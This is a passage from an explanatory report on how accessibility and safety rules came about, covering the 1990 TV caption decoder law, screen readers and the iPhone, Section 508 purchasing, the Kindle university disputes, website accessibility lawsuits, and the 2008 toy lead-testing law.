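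Television makers could have broken the deadlock by building a decoder into every set. But a company that did this alone would have paid for a circuit most of its customers had not asked for, and any resulting increase in captioning would have helped buyers of rival brands just as much. CBS, the third big commercial network, added to the uncertainty by favoring a competing text system and predicting that the decoders would soon be obsolete. It began using the standard captions in 1984, after deaf people protested at more than 100 of its affiliated stations.

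Lawsuits did not end the deadlock. From 1977, deaf Californians challenged the licences of Los Angeles stations without captions. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1983, holding that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, did not have to enforce the disability discrimination law against a public station. In a related case, an appeals court refused to cut off federal money to stations without captions because no regulation required captioning.

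Public funding did more to expand captioning. By 1988 the Department of Education had spent over $45 million on captioning and was paying about 40% of its cost. By 1989 nearly all prime-time programmes on the major networks had captions, although few homes could display them. Captions were still rare on basic cable channels, and only 90 of the country's 1,400 local stations captioned their news.

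### What the Act required and what manufacturers said

In 1988 a federal commission on deaf education recommended putting caption decoders in all new televisions. The chairman of the FCC preferred to leave the matter to the market, but Congress passed the Television Decoder Circuitry Act of 1990, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 15 October that year. From 1 July 1993, every television made in or imported into the United States with a screen of 13 inches or more had to be able to display captions, though the Act did not require anyone to caption programmes.

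The 13-inch threshold was a compromise. The networks had suggested exempting only sets of five inches or less, while the National Captioning Institute, a non-profit organisation that produced captions and sold decoders, wanted the requirement to start at 20 inches. Some manufacturers wanted to exempt small sets because these sold for barely more than they cost to make. The final threshold covered 96% of new sets.

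Building the decoder into the television was far cheaper than selling it separately. Early designs used several chips and might have added $50 or more to the price of a set. By October 1989 a company developing the technology expected a single chip to cost $5 and add $10 to $15 to the retail price, and it later predicted that the chip would cost $3 in large volumes. That prediction was too optimistic, as Television Digest (1992), a trade newsletter, put the cost of the chip that most makers planned to use at about $7. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that a separate decoder still cost $180 to $200.

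The EIA, the manufacturers' trade association, objected that everyone would pay for a feature that only a small minority needed. It called the bill a "regressive excise" tax and answered claims about literacy by saying that teaching people to read was the job of schools. The cost objection had some force, since chips at $7 each for the 20 million sets sold annually would cost $140 million, enough to buy 700,000 separate decoders at $200. The president of Philips's American television business told Television Digest that it might have been better to give devices to the people who needed them.

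Free boxes would probably have reached many deaf households sooner, since the Act did nothing for sets that people already owned. But they would not have solved the wiring problem, put captions in hotels and hospitals, or created the much larger audience that was supposed to persuade broadcasters to caption more. EIA proposed exempting sets under 20 inches and requiring only one captioned model in each larger size. The bill's supporters replied that this would cover only 40% of televisions, and the most expensive ones, although many deaf and elderly people had low incomes.

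### Why manufacturers needed a common rule

A manufacturer that sells 1 million televisions a year would spend $7 million to add the chip to all of them. If it raised its prices, customers who did not want captions could buy a rival's set, and if it didn't, it would lose the $7 million. Its sets would also make up only about 5% of annual sales, probably too few to change what the networks did. When every manufacturer has to include the chip, customers can't avoid the cost by switching brands, and about 20 million caption-ready sets reach homes each year. The chips also become cheaper to make at that volume.

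The two companies that broke with the rest of the industry already had a stake in captions. Sanyo Fisher made the separate decoders, and one of its managers agreed to testify for the bill. After EIA contacted Sanyo's president in Japan, the manager withdrew, citing the company's relationship with the association. Zenith, the last wholly American-owned television maker, did testify. It was putting several million dollars into decoder technology to get ahead of its competitors, and a rule that forced them to follow would protect that investment. EIA dropped its opposition in July 1990 in return for more time and some freedom in designing the circuits.

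Zenith's first caption-ready sets appeared in November 1991, 20 months before the deadline, at a suggested price $20 higher than similar models without captions. Its head of sales told Television Digest that many people had gladly paid the extra, but retailers were suggesting that some competitors would add captions in 1993 at no extra charge. According to the newsletter, manufacturers had absorbed the cost of every earlier government-mandated improvement. The Act put all manufacturers in the same position on cost, but it could not guarantee that any of them would recover the money.

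### Separating the 1990 Act from the 1996 mandate

Nearly 20 million American homes had sets with decoders by mid-1994, according to the FCC's 1996 report to Congress, *Closed Captioning and Video Description of Video Programming*. By 1996, an estimated 50 to 60 million homes had them. The 1990 law caused most of this increase, since people had bought only about 250,000 decoders during the 1980s and Zenith was the only company selling a range of caption-ready sets in 1992.

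The decoder law's effect on programmes is harder to isolate because the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required captions on the programmes themselves. The FCC's rules under that act took effect in January 1998. According to the National Association of the Deaf's *Closed Captioning Requirements*, they phased in over eight years, and all new, non-exempt English-language programmes had to have captions from January 2006. Growth in captioning before 1998 was therefore largely voluntary, although broadcasters could anticipate the mandate from about 1995. The table compares the two periods using figures from Strauss, the FCC report and a slide from Gallaudet University's *Closed Captioning*.

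| Measure | Before built-in decoders were common | 1995–96, before the mandate took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to show captions | just over 250,000 decoders sold by 1989 | 50 to 60 million homes |
| Network prime time | virtually all captioned in 1989 | virtually all captioned |
| CBS network programmes | 4 hours a day captioned in 1991 | 13.5 hours a day |
| Stations captioning local news | 90 of 1,400 in 1989 | 81.5%, according to a broadcasters' survey |
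| Basic cable | 5–10% of programming in 1993 | nearly 30% of prime time on the 20 largest networks |

Prime-time programs had captions before the decoders arrived, so the Act does not explain them. It is a more plausible cause of the growth at CBS, which came as millions of homes acquired caption-ready sets. Captioning of local news has another possible explanation. For $2,500 to $5,000, a station could buy equipment that turned newsreaders' scripts into captions at almost no further cost, although it missed anything unscripted. The two cable figures measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of the change.

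Captioning still needed a mandate, although the bill's supporters had hoped that a large audience might make one unnecessary. In 1996 the Department of Education was still paying about 40% of the cost of captioning. The FCC found that nobody had measured how many people used captions, so broadcasters could not show advertisers how many viewers the captions had brought in. Captioning recorded programmes cost $800 to $2,500 an hour however many people watched. Channels with small audiences therefore had the least reason to pay, as the earlier argument about fixed costs and small groups would predict, and the mandate had the most captioning left to add on cable.

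### Hearing viewers

People who could hear were buying decoders even when they cost $200. Hispanic and Asian Americans accounted for 40% of the National Captioning Institute's recent decoder sales, an official told Education Week (1990), and research had found that captions helped people learning English. Other studies reported better reading comprehension among schoolchildren who watched captioned programmes. Because of these findings, teachers' unions and literacy groups joined the campaign for the Act, giving it much broader support than deaf organisations alone could have provided.

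Hearing viewers found more uses for captions once television sets included them. Zenith's research on its early models found that far more people than expected used captions for reasons unrelated to hearing, including insomniacs who watched silently while their spouses slept. EIA had told Congress that captions would benefit only a small minority, but by July 1993 it was advertising them as a reading tutor and a way to follow a match when relatives were noisy. Strauss notes that EIA's posters at the launch event seemed to mention every advantage except access for people who could not hear.

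The institute had estimated that 100 million Americans could benefit, but it got that figure by adding up groups such as immigrants and children learning to read, many of whom may never have turned captions on. Better evidence comes from Britain, where the communications regulator Ofcom estimated in 2006 that about 7.5 million people used television subtitles, of whom some 6 million had no hearing impairment. Few of these viewers would have bought a special box, so manufacturers saw little sign that they would benefit until a rule put the feature in every set.

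### New products without captions

To allow for new technology, the Act covered any apparatus that received television pictures with sound. Within a few years people were watching television on personal computers, and it was unclear whether the Act applied. In March 1995 the FCC ruled that a computer needed a decoder if a shop sold it with a monitor showing at least 13 inches of picture. A typical "14-inch" monitor showed just under 13 inches. A television card sold separately did not need a decoder. Lawyers for Cirrus, a company that already included decoders in its products, had asked deaf organisations to help get the rule enforced against its competitors. In December 1995 the organisations asked the FCC to cover all such components, and Strauss reports that they had received no ruling 11 years later.

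Digital televisions went on sale in 1998, but the FCC did not adopt caption display standards for them until 2000, in its *Closed Captioning Requirements for Digital Television Receivers*. Manufacturers were not required to include captions until July 2002.

Online video then created a larger gap, because the 1996 mandate did not cover it. A programme captioned on television could lose its captions when the same company put it on the internet. YouTube opened in 2005 and did not let uploaders add captions until 2008. Netflix began streaming in January 2007 with no captions. The National Council on Disability, a federal agency, had already called for new safeguards in *The Need for Federal Legislation and Regulation Prohibiting Telecommunications and Information Services Discrimination* (2006), and a coalition of disability organisations spent the next few years lobbying for them. The result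 was the Twenty-First Century Communications and Video Accessibility Act, which President Obama signed on 8 October 2010. The National Association of the Deaf says it helped to pass the law.

The 2010 Act required online captions for programmes that had appeared on American television with captions, but not for video made only for the internet. The first deadline, for recorded programmes that had not been edited for the internet, was 30 September 2012, more than five and a half years after Netflix began streaming. The Act also extended the decoder requirement to devices with smaller screens where this was achievable. The National Association of the Deaf sued Netflix in 2011 under the Americans with Disabilities Act, and in a 2012 consent judgment Netflix agreed to caption everything it streamed by 2014. Netflix's caption coverage was therefore partly a result of the lawsuit, as well as of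 the 2010 Act.

Twitter repeated the pattern on 17 June 2020, when it introduced voice posts on iPhones without captions. Deaf users objected at once. The company had been relying on employees who volunteered to work on accessibility alongside their normal jobs. Twitter apologised, announced two dedicated accessibility teams that September, and added automatic captions on 15 July 2021. The 13-month lag was far shorter than for television. Public criticism was the immediate cause of the change, since the captioning rules for television programmes did not apply to users' recordings. Twitter could also add captions through software, without anyone replacing a device. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, it laid off its accessibility team.

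## Screen readers: government purchasing and disability lawsuits

Blind people need screen readers, which do roughly the reverse of captioning. These programs speak the contents of a display or send them to a device with moving braille dots. The user steps through the items one at a time.

A screen reader usually works from the underlying software rather than the picture on the screen. It takes a name, a type and a current state for each item, so a blind shopper might hear "gift wrap, tick box, not ticked". The developer has to supply the name. If a button shows a magnifying glass and has no label in its code, the shopper may hear only "button". If three boxes on a payment page are unlabelled, they all sound alike, and the shopper cannot tell which one is for the card number. *Internet Accessibility for the Disabled* (2008), a post on a law blog, explains that blind people can buy the software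 and still be shut out of a site that its owner has not coded properly.

Labels take little work when developers write them as they build. Adding them later means searching a finished product for every gap, and the next redesign can create new ones. A company therefore has to keep checking that its software works with a screen reader, whereas a caption decoder works for as long as the television does.

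### Two years without a screen reader on the iPhone

Apple began selling the iPhone on 29 June 2007 without a screen reader, and its flat glass screen gave blind people almost nothing to feel. Apple knew how to make a screen reader, having included one called VoiceOver in its Macs since 2005. Owners of some other mobile phones could buy a screen reader for about $300.

Apple introduced VoiceOver to the iPhone with the 3GS on 19 June 2009, at no extra charge. Users could touch the screen to hear the item under their finger and double-tap to select it. The protection lag was just under two years, if a built-in feature that users must switch on counts as the default, as it did for captions. People who owned either of the first two models had to buy a newer one to get VoiceOver, because Apple never added it to those phones.

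Between the two dates, Apple was in a dispute over iTunes, the program people used to buy music and, at the time, to set up an iPhone. CBS News' *Apple Eases iTunes Access For The Blind* describes a blind 17-year-old in Massachusetts who got rid of his iPod because he needed help to buy songs. The National Federation of the Blind asked the state's attorney general to step in, and she told Apple that it was breaking federal and state disability law, according to Adweek's *Apple to Redesign iTunes for the Blind*. The state, which also provides education, had approached Apple so that blind students could use iTunes U, the part of the store where universities published lectures, according to an official quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple makes iTunes 8, iTunes U content accessible to the blind*.

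The National Federation of the Blind (2008) announced on 26 September 2008 that Apple had agreed to make iTunes U fully accessible by the end of that year and the rest of iTunes by 30 June 2009. Eleven days before the second deadline, VoiceOver appeared on the iPhone, which makes the agreement look like the cause.

But the agreement concerned iTunes on Mac and Windows computers, not the phone. Redesigning a screen reader for touch may well have taken longer than the nine months between the agreement and the 3GS, in which case Apple started before the agreement. Apple had also released a more accessible version of iTunes 17 days before the announcement, though perhaps because of the negotiations. Section 255 of the Communications Act, which required phone makers to make handsets accessible where they could readily do so, may also have influenced Apple. That law was in force when the first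 iPhone went on sale, so it cannot alone explain why VoiceOver came to the iPhone in 2009. A link between the iTunes dispute and the iPhone is plausible but unproved without Apple's internal records.

The attorney general predicted that Apple's competitors "will have to or want to do this". Google added a screen reader to its Android phone software in 2009, but blind users could not explore a touch screen with it until late 2011, about three years after the first Android phone.

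### Section 508, from the law to the purchase

The US government buys a great deal of software. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies, with some exceptions, to ensure that the technology they develop, buy, maintain or use gives disabled employees and members of the public access comparable to everyone else's.

Section 508 originally relied on non-binding guidelines when it was enacted in 1986, and agencies largely ignored them. Congress made it enforceable in an amendment that President Clinton signed on 7 August 1998. The statute, reproduced in the FCC's *Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act*, gave a federal agency called the Access Board 18 months to write a technical standard. The board took 28 months and published the standard on 21 December 2000, according to the U.S. Access Board's *Celebrating 25 Years of Section 508 Standards* (2026). Disabled people could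 file complaints against an agency or sue it from 21 June 2001, and the purchasing rules covered contracts awarded from 25 June, as Corada's *Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act* explains. These complaints and suits are against the agency, not the company that sold it the software.

In January 2017 the board revised the standard and adopted version 2.0 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which an international web standards body maintains. Among other things, the guidelines require text alternatives for images and names for buttons and form fields. Version 2.0 was already eight years old, and a newer version appeared in 2018.

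Before a sale, the vendor usually fills in a conformance report, a form that lists every accessibility requirement. Under the federal guide *How to Create an Accessibility Conformance Report*, the vendor must test the product and mark each requirement "supports", "partially supports", "does not support" or "not applicable". "Does not support" means that most of the product's functions fail the requirement, so a vendor could write "partially supports" when nearly half of them fail, although it would have to explain the entry.

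The agency compares the reports and chooses a product. It can also ask for a demonstration or try the product itself, as *Accessibility in Procurement* advises. After delivery, it should check that the product matches the vendor's claims.

*Understanding Section 508 Exceptions*, another federal guide, sets out when an agency may buy or keep something that does not conform. The exemptions cover national security systems, older products that met the previous standard and have been unaltered since January 2018, controls that only maintenance staff use, and equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally for its own work. An agency can also claim that conforming would be an undue burden or would fundamentally change the product, but it must justify this in writing and give disabled people the information in another way.

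The exception that matters most to competition, "best meets", applies when no commercial product meets the whole standard. The agency must then buy the one that comes closest while still serving its needs. If three companies sell payroll software and all three products fail the standard, one company will still win the contract. If one of them then fixes its product and the others do not, agencies can no longer use the exception and the other two lose the business. The rule therefore rewards a company for getting ahead of its rivals, but it has little effect in a market where none of them tries. In the latest federal audit, agencies reported 1,058 current exceptions of the three kinds counted, and 979 of them were "best meets". About half of agencies did not track exceptions at all.

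### What happened when auditors checked

The Justice Department is supposed to report regularly on compliance, but it published nothing between 2012 and 2023. The *Section 508 Report to Congress and the President* (2023), from the Justice Department and the General Services Administration (GSA), relied largely on agencies' own data. Agencies reported that 90% of the public web pages they had tested conformed, but the figure fell to 70% when one agency's automated results were removed. Most testing was apparently automated, and automated tests cover only 25% to 30% of the standard. When GSA, which handles much of the government's purchasing, tested popular PDF documents itself, it found at least one fault in 74% of them.

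Self-reporting can also make honest departments look worse. The report praised the Department of Labor as one of only two departments to reach the top level in every category of programme management. Yet Labor was one of four departments that reported conformance of 50% or less for their public websites, according to Federal News Network's *After 10 years, limited maturity of agencies’ Section 508 programs ‘largely unchanged’*. Labor may have had worse websites than other departments, or it may have tested its own more thoroughly.

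GSA now publishes an audit every year. In fiscal year 2024, 23% of the most-visited public web pages and 20% of internal ones fully conformed, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment*. The latest figures, in GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, are 37% and 41%. GSA warns against treating the increase as an improvement, because it changed the questions and fewer agencies took part. The average conformance score was 1.96 out of 5. Agencies had tested only 5% of their software and 4% of their hardware in the past year.

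The 2025 audit also covered each stage of a purchase. The table shows the share of the 60 agencies that took each step "almost always" (at least 90% of the time).

| Step in the purchase | Agencies that almost always take it |
|---|---|
| Consider accessibility in market research | 38% |
| Put all applicable requirements in the request for bids | 48% |
| Consider accessibility when evaluating bids | 42% |
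| Put compliance or performance clauses in the contract | 38% |
| Verify what the vendor delivers | 30% |
| Raise faults with the vendor | 45% |

About a quarter of agencies rarely or never verified deliveries. GSA also found no meaningful correlation between agencies' purchasing scores and the accessibility of their tested technology, though better testing and repair did correlate with better results. A condition of sale has little force if the supplier can expect the buyer to take its word. Agencies complained that vendors' conformance reports were inconsistent or unreliable.

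### The European purchasing standard

The European Commission asked for a common accessibility standard for public purchasing in December 2005. Europe's standards bodies published EN 301 549 in February 2014, more than eight years later. It covers hardware, software, websites, documents and support services, and includes a way to check each requirement. The 2021 version uses WCAG 2.1, so its web requirements are newer than those of Section 508.

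An EU law of 2014 requires public buyers to consider disabled people's needs when they specify something that people will use, except in justified cases. A city buying library software can name the European accessibility standard, EN 301 549, in its tender, list the parts that apply and make the winning bidder prove conformance before payment. A vendor can use much the same paperwork in Europe and the United States because the American template has an edition for the European standard, as Texas A&M University's *Why Accessibility Documentation Matters* notes. That lowers the cost of serving a group that is small in any one country. However, the standard does not oblige buyers to check conformance, so European purchasing can fail at that stage, as American purchasing can.

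### The Kindle and the universities

Amazon's e-book reader, the Kindle, shows what a few customers can achieve by refusing to buy. Amazon launched it in November 2007. The second model, released in February 2009, could read a book aloud but did not speak its menus, so a blind person could not find a book or start the speech without help. After authors objected that reading aloud threatened audiobook sales, Amazon let publishers turn the speech off for their titles.

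In May 2009 Amazon announced a larger model, the Kindle DX, and six American universities agreed to try it for textbooks that autumn. In June the National Federation of the Blind, the American Council of the Blind and a blind student sued one of them, Arizona State University. The two organizations also complained to federal civil rights offices about the other five. Universities must not discriminate against disabled students, so they could be sued for choosing the device even though Amazon had designed it.

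In November 2009, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Syracuse University said they would not adopt the Kindle widely until blind students could use it. On 7 December, Amazon promised to add spoken menus. In January 2010, Arizona State, Case Western Reserve, Pace and Reed agreed in settlements not to buy, require or recommend the device after the trials unless it was fully accessible to blind students. The third Kindle went on sale in August 2010 with spoken menus.

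The new model came two years and nine months after the Kindle's launch, but only 14 months after the lawsuit. Amazon was not a party to the settlements and made its promise before the universities signed them, so the settlements cannot have caused the promise. The complaints and the November refusals are more likely causes. The trials were small, but Amazon wanted to enter the textbook market, and its rivals could have used an inaccessible Kindle against it on every campus.

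Amazon did not keep this improvement in all its later Kindles, and the universities' commitments did not require it to. In 2011 it introduced a cheaper Kindle with no sound, and the popular Paperwhite of 2012 had none either. Leaving out the speaker and headphone socket saved money and space on devices that Amazon sold mainly to sighted readers.

In 2015, New York City's schools, another large buyer, were about to approve a $30 million contract for e-books from Amazon but postponed the vote after the Federation objected. Amazon and the Federation announced in March 2016 that they would work together on accessibility, and the city approved the contract in April. Later that year Amazon released a basic Kindle with a screen reader that worked through Bluetooth headphones. The timing again suggests that the buyer mattered, although Amazon was already adding screen readers to its tablets.

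### Target and the lawsuits that followed

Blind shoppers have relied on lawsuits because no large customer buys a shop's website on their behalf. In February 2006 the Federation sued the retailer Target, whose site lacked text for many images and required a mouse to complete a purchase. Target argued that disability law applied only to its physical shops. That September, a federal judge in California let the case proceed to the extent that the website kept blind people from enjoying what the shops offered. The ruling left unclear whether the law covers purely online businesses, and courts still disagree.

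Target settled in August 2008 without admitting that it had broken the law. It agreed to make the site accessible by early 2009, let the National Federation of the Blind test it, and pay $6 million into a fund for blind Californians. *New Settlements Suggest Online Retailers Should Focus on Web Site Accessibility* reports payments of up to $3,500 a claim, with two claims allowed per person, so the fund could pay about 1,700 claims in full. The fund was less than 0.01% of Target's annual revenue, so the precedent and the cost of continuing the lawsuit probably mattered more than the damages. The head of Target.com said in a statement released by the Federation that the company had already made "significant enhancements".

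Lawsuits over website accessibility later became routine. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw, which defends businesses, counted 814 in federal courts in 2017 and 2,452 in 2024. Critics object that a small number of lawyers and plaintiffs file many near-identical complaints, collect settlements and move on without checking that the sites have been repaired. The legal incentives make this plausible. Under federal disability law, a private plaintiff who sues a business can win a repair order and legal fees but not damages, though some states also allow damages. Both sides can save money by settling early, usually on confidential terms.

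QualityLogic's *Accessibility Industry Update* (2026), a newsletter from a company that sells accessibility testing, reports that a Florida flower shop paid $7,000 to settle a website suit. It also reports that three businesses sued accessiBe, which sells an automated accessibility tool, because they had been sued themselves after installing it. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had made accessiBe pay $1 million over its claims that the tool could make any website comply with WCAG. Fear of lawsuits can evidently create a market for products that look like repairs. But the newsletter also describes a New York court dismissing a suit against the eyewear seller Moscot after the company showed that it had fixed the faults, so a real repair can be a good defence.

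The low expected cost of a lawsuit may explain why most owners do nothing. Even if all 2,452 federal suits in 2024 had been against the roughly 436,000 ".com" sites in a large survey of popular home pages, each site would have had about a 0.6% chance of being sued that year. At $7,000 a settlement, a rough estimate of the expected cost is $40 a year. Legal fees raise the figure, and retailers are much more likely to be sued, but for many sites the expected cost is still less than an hour of a developer's pay.

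States are making such suits riskier to bring. By April 2026, both houses of Georgia's legislature had passed a bill that would let businesses sue over abusive accessibility claims. Suits against public bodies can cost more to lose. A federal appeals court recently restored awards of $218,500 and $24,000 to two students who had sued the Los Angeles community colleges. Awards of that size give colleges a reason to question suppliers before buying.

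### The open web after two decades

WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, scans the home pages of the million most popular websites each year. In February 2026 it detected WCAG failures on 95.9% of them, up from 94.8% a year earlier and slightly below the 97.8% in 2019, according to figures Ott collected in *This Still Not for Everyone*. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports that the average page had 56.1 errors, up from 51. Form fields without labels appeared on 51% of pages.

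A page with a single patch of faint text counts as a failure, just like one that a blind person cannot use at all. Automated tools also miss many faults. HTTP Archive, which runs a similar survey, cites a comparison in which every tool detected less than half. The average home page grew from 1,257 elements in 2025 to 1,437 in 2026, so errors per element fell slightly, from 4.1% to 3.9%, but a blind visitor still meets more barriers on the page. WebAIM suspects that code written with AI contributed to the increase, but the survey did not test this.

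Comparing types of site gives more evidence about causes. American government sites (.gov) averaged 18.5 errors in 2026, about a third of the overall average, and university sites (.edu) averaged 23. WebAIM (2025) found an average of 71.2 errors on shopping sites, the most of any category, even though online shops are the most frequent targets of American website lawsuits.

That pattern fits the view that a standard backed by a public duty works better than scattered lawsuits, but there are other explanations. Shopping sites have more images and advertising, which are associated with more errors, and lawyers may sue shops because their sites are easy to fault. Comparing government sites with each other avoids some of this problem. In 2025, sites that WebAIM classed as government averaged 37.2 errors worldwide, compared with 19.6 for ".gov" addresses. American rules and language may each account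 for part of that gap. English-language pages of all kinds averaged 39.8 errors, while pages in Korean, whose speakers also tend to get protections late, averaged 86.4.

### Two newer rules

The European Accessibility Act, which the EU adopted in 2019, extends accessibility duties from public buyers to private sellers. Since 28 June 2025 it has applied to new computers, smartphones and e-readers, and to services such as online shopping, banking and e-books. A company can no longer avoid the requirement by giving up government customers. The Act exempts very small service businesses and lets companies argue that compliance would be a disproportionate burden. Some existing service contracts can run until 2030. National authorities enforce the Act, and penalties vary by country.

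When the Act took effect, the standards bodies had not finished the version of EN 301 549 meant to support it, so companies lacked a settled way to prove compliance. In November 2025 French disability organisations took four supermarket chains to court over their shopping sites. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), a web developer's blog post, contrasts the new law with WebAIM's worse results. Those results are weak evidence that the Act has failed, because WebAIM ran its scan only eight months after the Act began to apply and included sites from around the world.

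In the United States, the Justice Department first suggested detailed rules for state and local government websites in 2010, withdrew the plan in 2017 and adopted a final rule in April 2024. The rule requires websites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1, including those a government provides through a contractor, so it also puts pressure on suppliers. Governments serving 50,000 people or more had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Four days before that deadline, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved it to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts now have until 26 April 2028.

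Associations of universities and schools had asked for more time, saying they lacked money and staff. The department agreed, adding that AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible material in bulk. Disability organisations replied that the rule had already been through 14 years of consideration and compromise. The department estimated that the delay would save governments about $2.8 billion over ten years, but it could not quantify what disabled people would lose. According to its table, about $1.7 billion of the saving comes from avoiding a year's running costs by starting later.

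In the meantime, people can still sue under the general duty not to discriminate. The department has said it may propose changes to the rule's substance before the new deadlines, and it left open the possibility of another delay. If the 2027 date holds, the first governments will have to comply almost 17 years after the department first proposed the idea.

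## Toys: testing before sale, from lead paint to talking AI toys

Parents choose and pay for most toys, so the market should protect children better with toys than with free apps, but only from hazards parents can detect. A parent can check a teddy bear for loose eyes but can't see lead in paint, and lead's effects on a child's development may not appear for years.

### Recalls before 2008

The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) already enforced some binding rules for toys, including a limit on lead in paint of 600 parts per million (ppm). Many other requirements appeared only in ASTM F963, a voluntary standard from the private body ASTM International. No federal law required companies to have their toys tested by an independent laboratory before selling them.

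The agency relied mainly on recalls. A recall could start with a complaint to the agency or the company, or with a sample that the agency tested, as Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) explain in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*. Companies had to report a dangerous defect within 24 hours of having good evidence of it. Of the toys recalled in 2007, 78% were no longer on active sale, so companies were mostly asking families to return toys that children were already using.

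In 2007 the CPSC issued 212 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 94 a year earlier, according to the published version of the study (2012). Lead was the reason for 52% of the toy recalls, compared with 13% over the previous three years. The toy company RC2 recalled 1.5 million Thomas the Tank Engine wooden railway toys in June and another 200,000 in September. On 2 August Mattel, the largest American toy maker, recalled 967,000 Fisher-Price toys, most of them Dora the Explorer and Sesame Street products. Some toys that Mattel recalled that summer had lead levels of up to 110,000 ppm, almost 200 times the limit.

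A standard already made it illegal to sell those toys. The problem was that nobody independent had to check whether toys met it.

### Did buyers punish the makers?

If parents avoid companies that sell dangerous toys, those companies have a reason to test. Freedman and colleagues looked for this avoidance by parents in American sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007. Their data came from a market research firm whose panel of shoppers recorded 156,524 purchases of 10,847 different toys.

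About half of toy sales happen around Christmas, so the economists compared the last three months of each year. They also calculated an adjusted change, for which they divided a company's Christmas sales by its sales in the first three months of the same year, to account for toys that were already gaining or losing popularity before the recalls.

| Company | Recalls in 2007 | Change in units sold, Christmas 2006 to 2007 | Adjusted change |
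|---|---|---|---|
| Whole infant and preschool market | – | −13% | −24% |
| Mattel | 12 | −17% | −18% |
| RC2 | 3 | −11% | −49% |
| Hasbro | 2 | −3% | −25% |
| LeapFrog | 0 | −22% | −34% |
| Tomy | 0 | −60% | −74% |

Sales fell across the market, but the number of recalls does not predict which companies lost most. Mattel did worse than the market before adjusting for sales earlier in the year, but better after the adjustment. The adjustment makes an even larger difference for RC2's Thomas vehicles. Their Christmas sales fell 11%, from 3.86 million to 3.42 million, but the adjusted fall was 58% because sales in early 2007 had been more than double those of early 2006.

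The economists then compared 203 combinations of manufacturer and toy type, such as Mattel's bath toys, over the three Christmases. They controlled for each combination's usual sales and for changes that affected every company. A recalled type of toy sold about 28% fewer units relative to the same maker's other types, but this result was significant only at the 10% level. Makers with no recalls sold about 24% fewer units than in 2005.

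The combined estimates show only a weak penalty for companies that recalled toys. The types of toy they had recalled also sold about 24% fewer units than in 2005, but companies with no recalls had almost exactly the same loss. The recalling companies' other toys sold slightly more than in 2005. Freedman and colleagues suggest that large companies may have promoted their unaffected products, or that parents may not have known which company made which toy (Mattel owns Fisher-Price, for example).

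Sales fell clearly after recalls that produced more than 100 newspaper articles within a month, but the study detected no fall after recalls that produced fewer than ten. All the recalls with more than 100 articles involved Mattel. Buyers seem to have distinguished reasonably between products. After the recall of Mattel's Dora figures, adjusted sales of other companies' Dora products rose by more than 40%. Thomas toys are much more alike than Dora products, and adjusted sales of Thomas vehicles from companies other than RC2 fell by 43%.

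Investors reacted to the industry's problems more than to individual recalls. Between late May and the end of 2007, shares in toy companies with recalls lost about 26% of their value, and shares in those without lost about 8%. But on average, a company's share price barely moved when it announced a recall.

The study had no comparison group of toy buyers unaware of the recalls, and the economy was weakening by Christmas 2007. But book sales were steady and video game sales rose, so a general fall in spending is a less likely explanation for the drop in toy sales. Shoppers may also have bought fewer but more expensive toys, since the market's adjusted sales fell less in dollars than in units.

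If these estimates are right, careful companies paid part of the cost of other companies' carelessness. That gives each company less reason to spend more on testing, but gives the industry as a whole a reason to want a common rule. In September 2007 the main American toy trade association asked the government to require safety testing. Television manufacturers, who were not losing sales over captions, had fought the caption rule until shortly before it passed.

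### What the 2008 Act required

After nearly a year of hearings, the U.S. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 with support from both parties. President George W. Bush signed it on 14 August 2008, 14 months after the first Thomas recall.

The Act cut the limit for lead in paint from 600 to 90 ppm, effective August 2009. It also limited lead in every other part of a children's product that a child could reach, to 600 ppm in February 2009, 300 ppm in August 2009 and 100 ppm in August 2011. The 100 ppm limit applied unless the CPSC found it technically impossible for a product to meet.

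ASTM F963 became compulsory in February 2009. The Act also included a way to keep the standard current, which the rules for government software lacked. When ASTM International revises F963, the new version becomes law 180 days after the CPSC receives notice, unless the agency decides that the change does not improve safety.

A manufacturer must send samples of a children's product to an accredited laboratory, which tests them against each rule that applies. The manufacturer, or the importer for products made abroad, then certifies that the product complies. According to CPSC's *Toy Safety*, the toy standard covers toys for children under 14, but outside testing is required only for products intended mainly for children aged 12 and under. Labels must also identify the batch so that a company can trace a fault.

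The agency counted 172 toy recalls in the 2008 fiscal year and 34 in the 2011 fiscal year. These figures are not directly comparable with the calendar-year counts above. It is hard to credit the fall to independent testing alone, because although outside tests for lead paint began in late 2008, the agency put off enforcing many other testing requirements until the end of 2011. Retailers' demands for tests, more inspections at ports and lower toy production during the recession may all have contributed.

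Injury figures don't help much either, because lead rarely sends a child to an emergency department. Children's blood lead levels had also been falling for decades, largely because of the end of leaded petrol. The Act probably kept many contaminated toys out of shops, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much harm it prevented.

### Small makers and the 2011 amendments

Testing has a large fixed cost. If a laboratory charges $500 to test a wooden train, the test adds half a cent per train for a company that makes 100,000, but $10 per train for a workshop that makes 50. Craft workers complained that they would have to close because large companies had imported contaminated toys. They also objected to testing materials such as untreated wood, which was very unlikely to contain much lead. The new lead limits also applied to charity shops' stock, which the shops could not afford to test.

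The Act allowed a manufacturer to use its own laboratory if the agency was satisfied that managers could not influence the results. The agency approved several of Mattel's laboratories in 2009, so the company with the most publicised recalls could test its own toys, while small companies with no recalls had to pay outside laboratories.

The CPSC first responded by postponing enforcement and exempting some materials. Congress then amended the Act on 12 August 2011, two days before the 100 ppm lead limit took effect. The amendment applied the new limit only to products made after the limit took effect, and it exempted most second-hand products from all the lead limits. The limits still covered second-hand children's metal jewellery and any second-hand product the seller knew to be contaminated. Congress also exempted off-road vehicles and set looser limits for metal bicycle parts.

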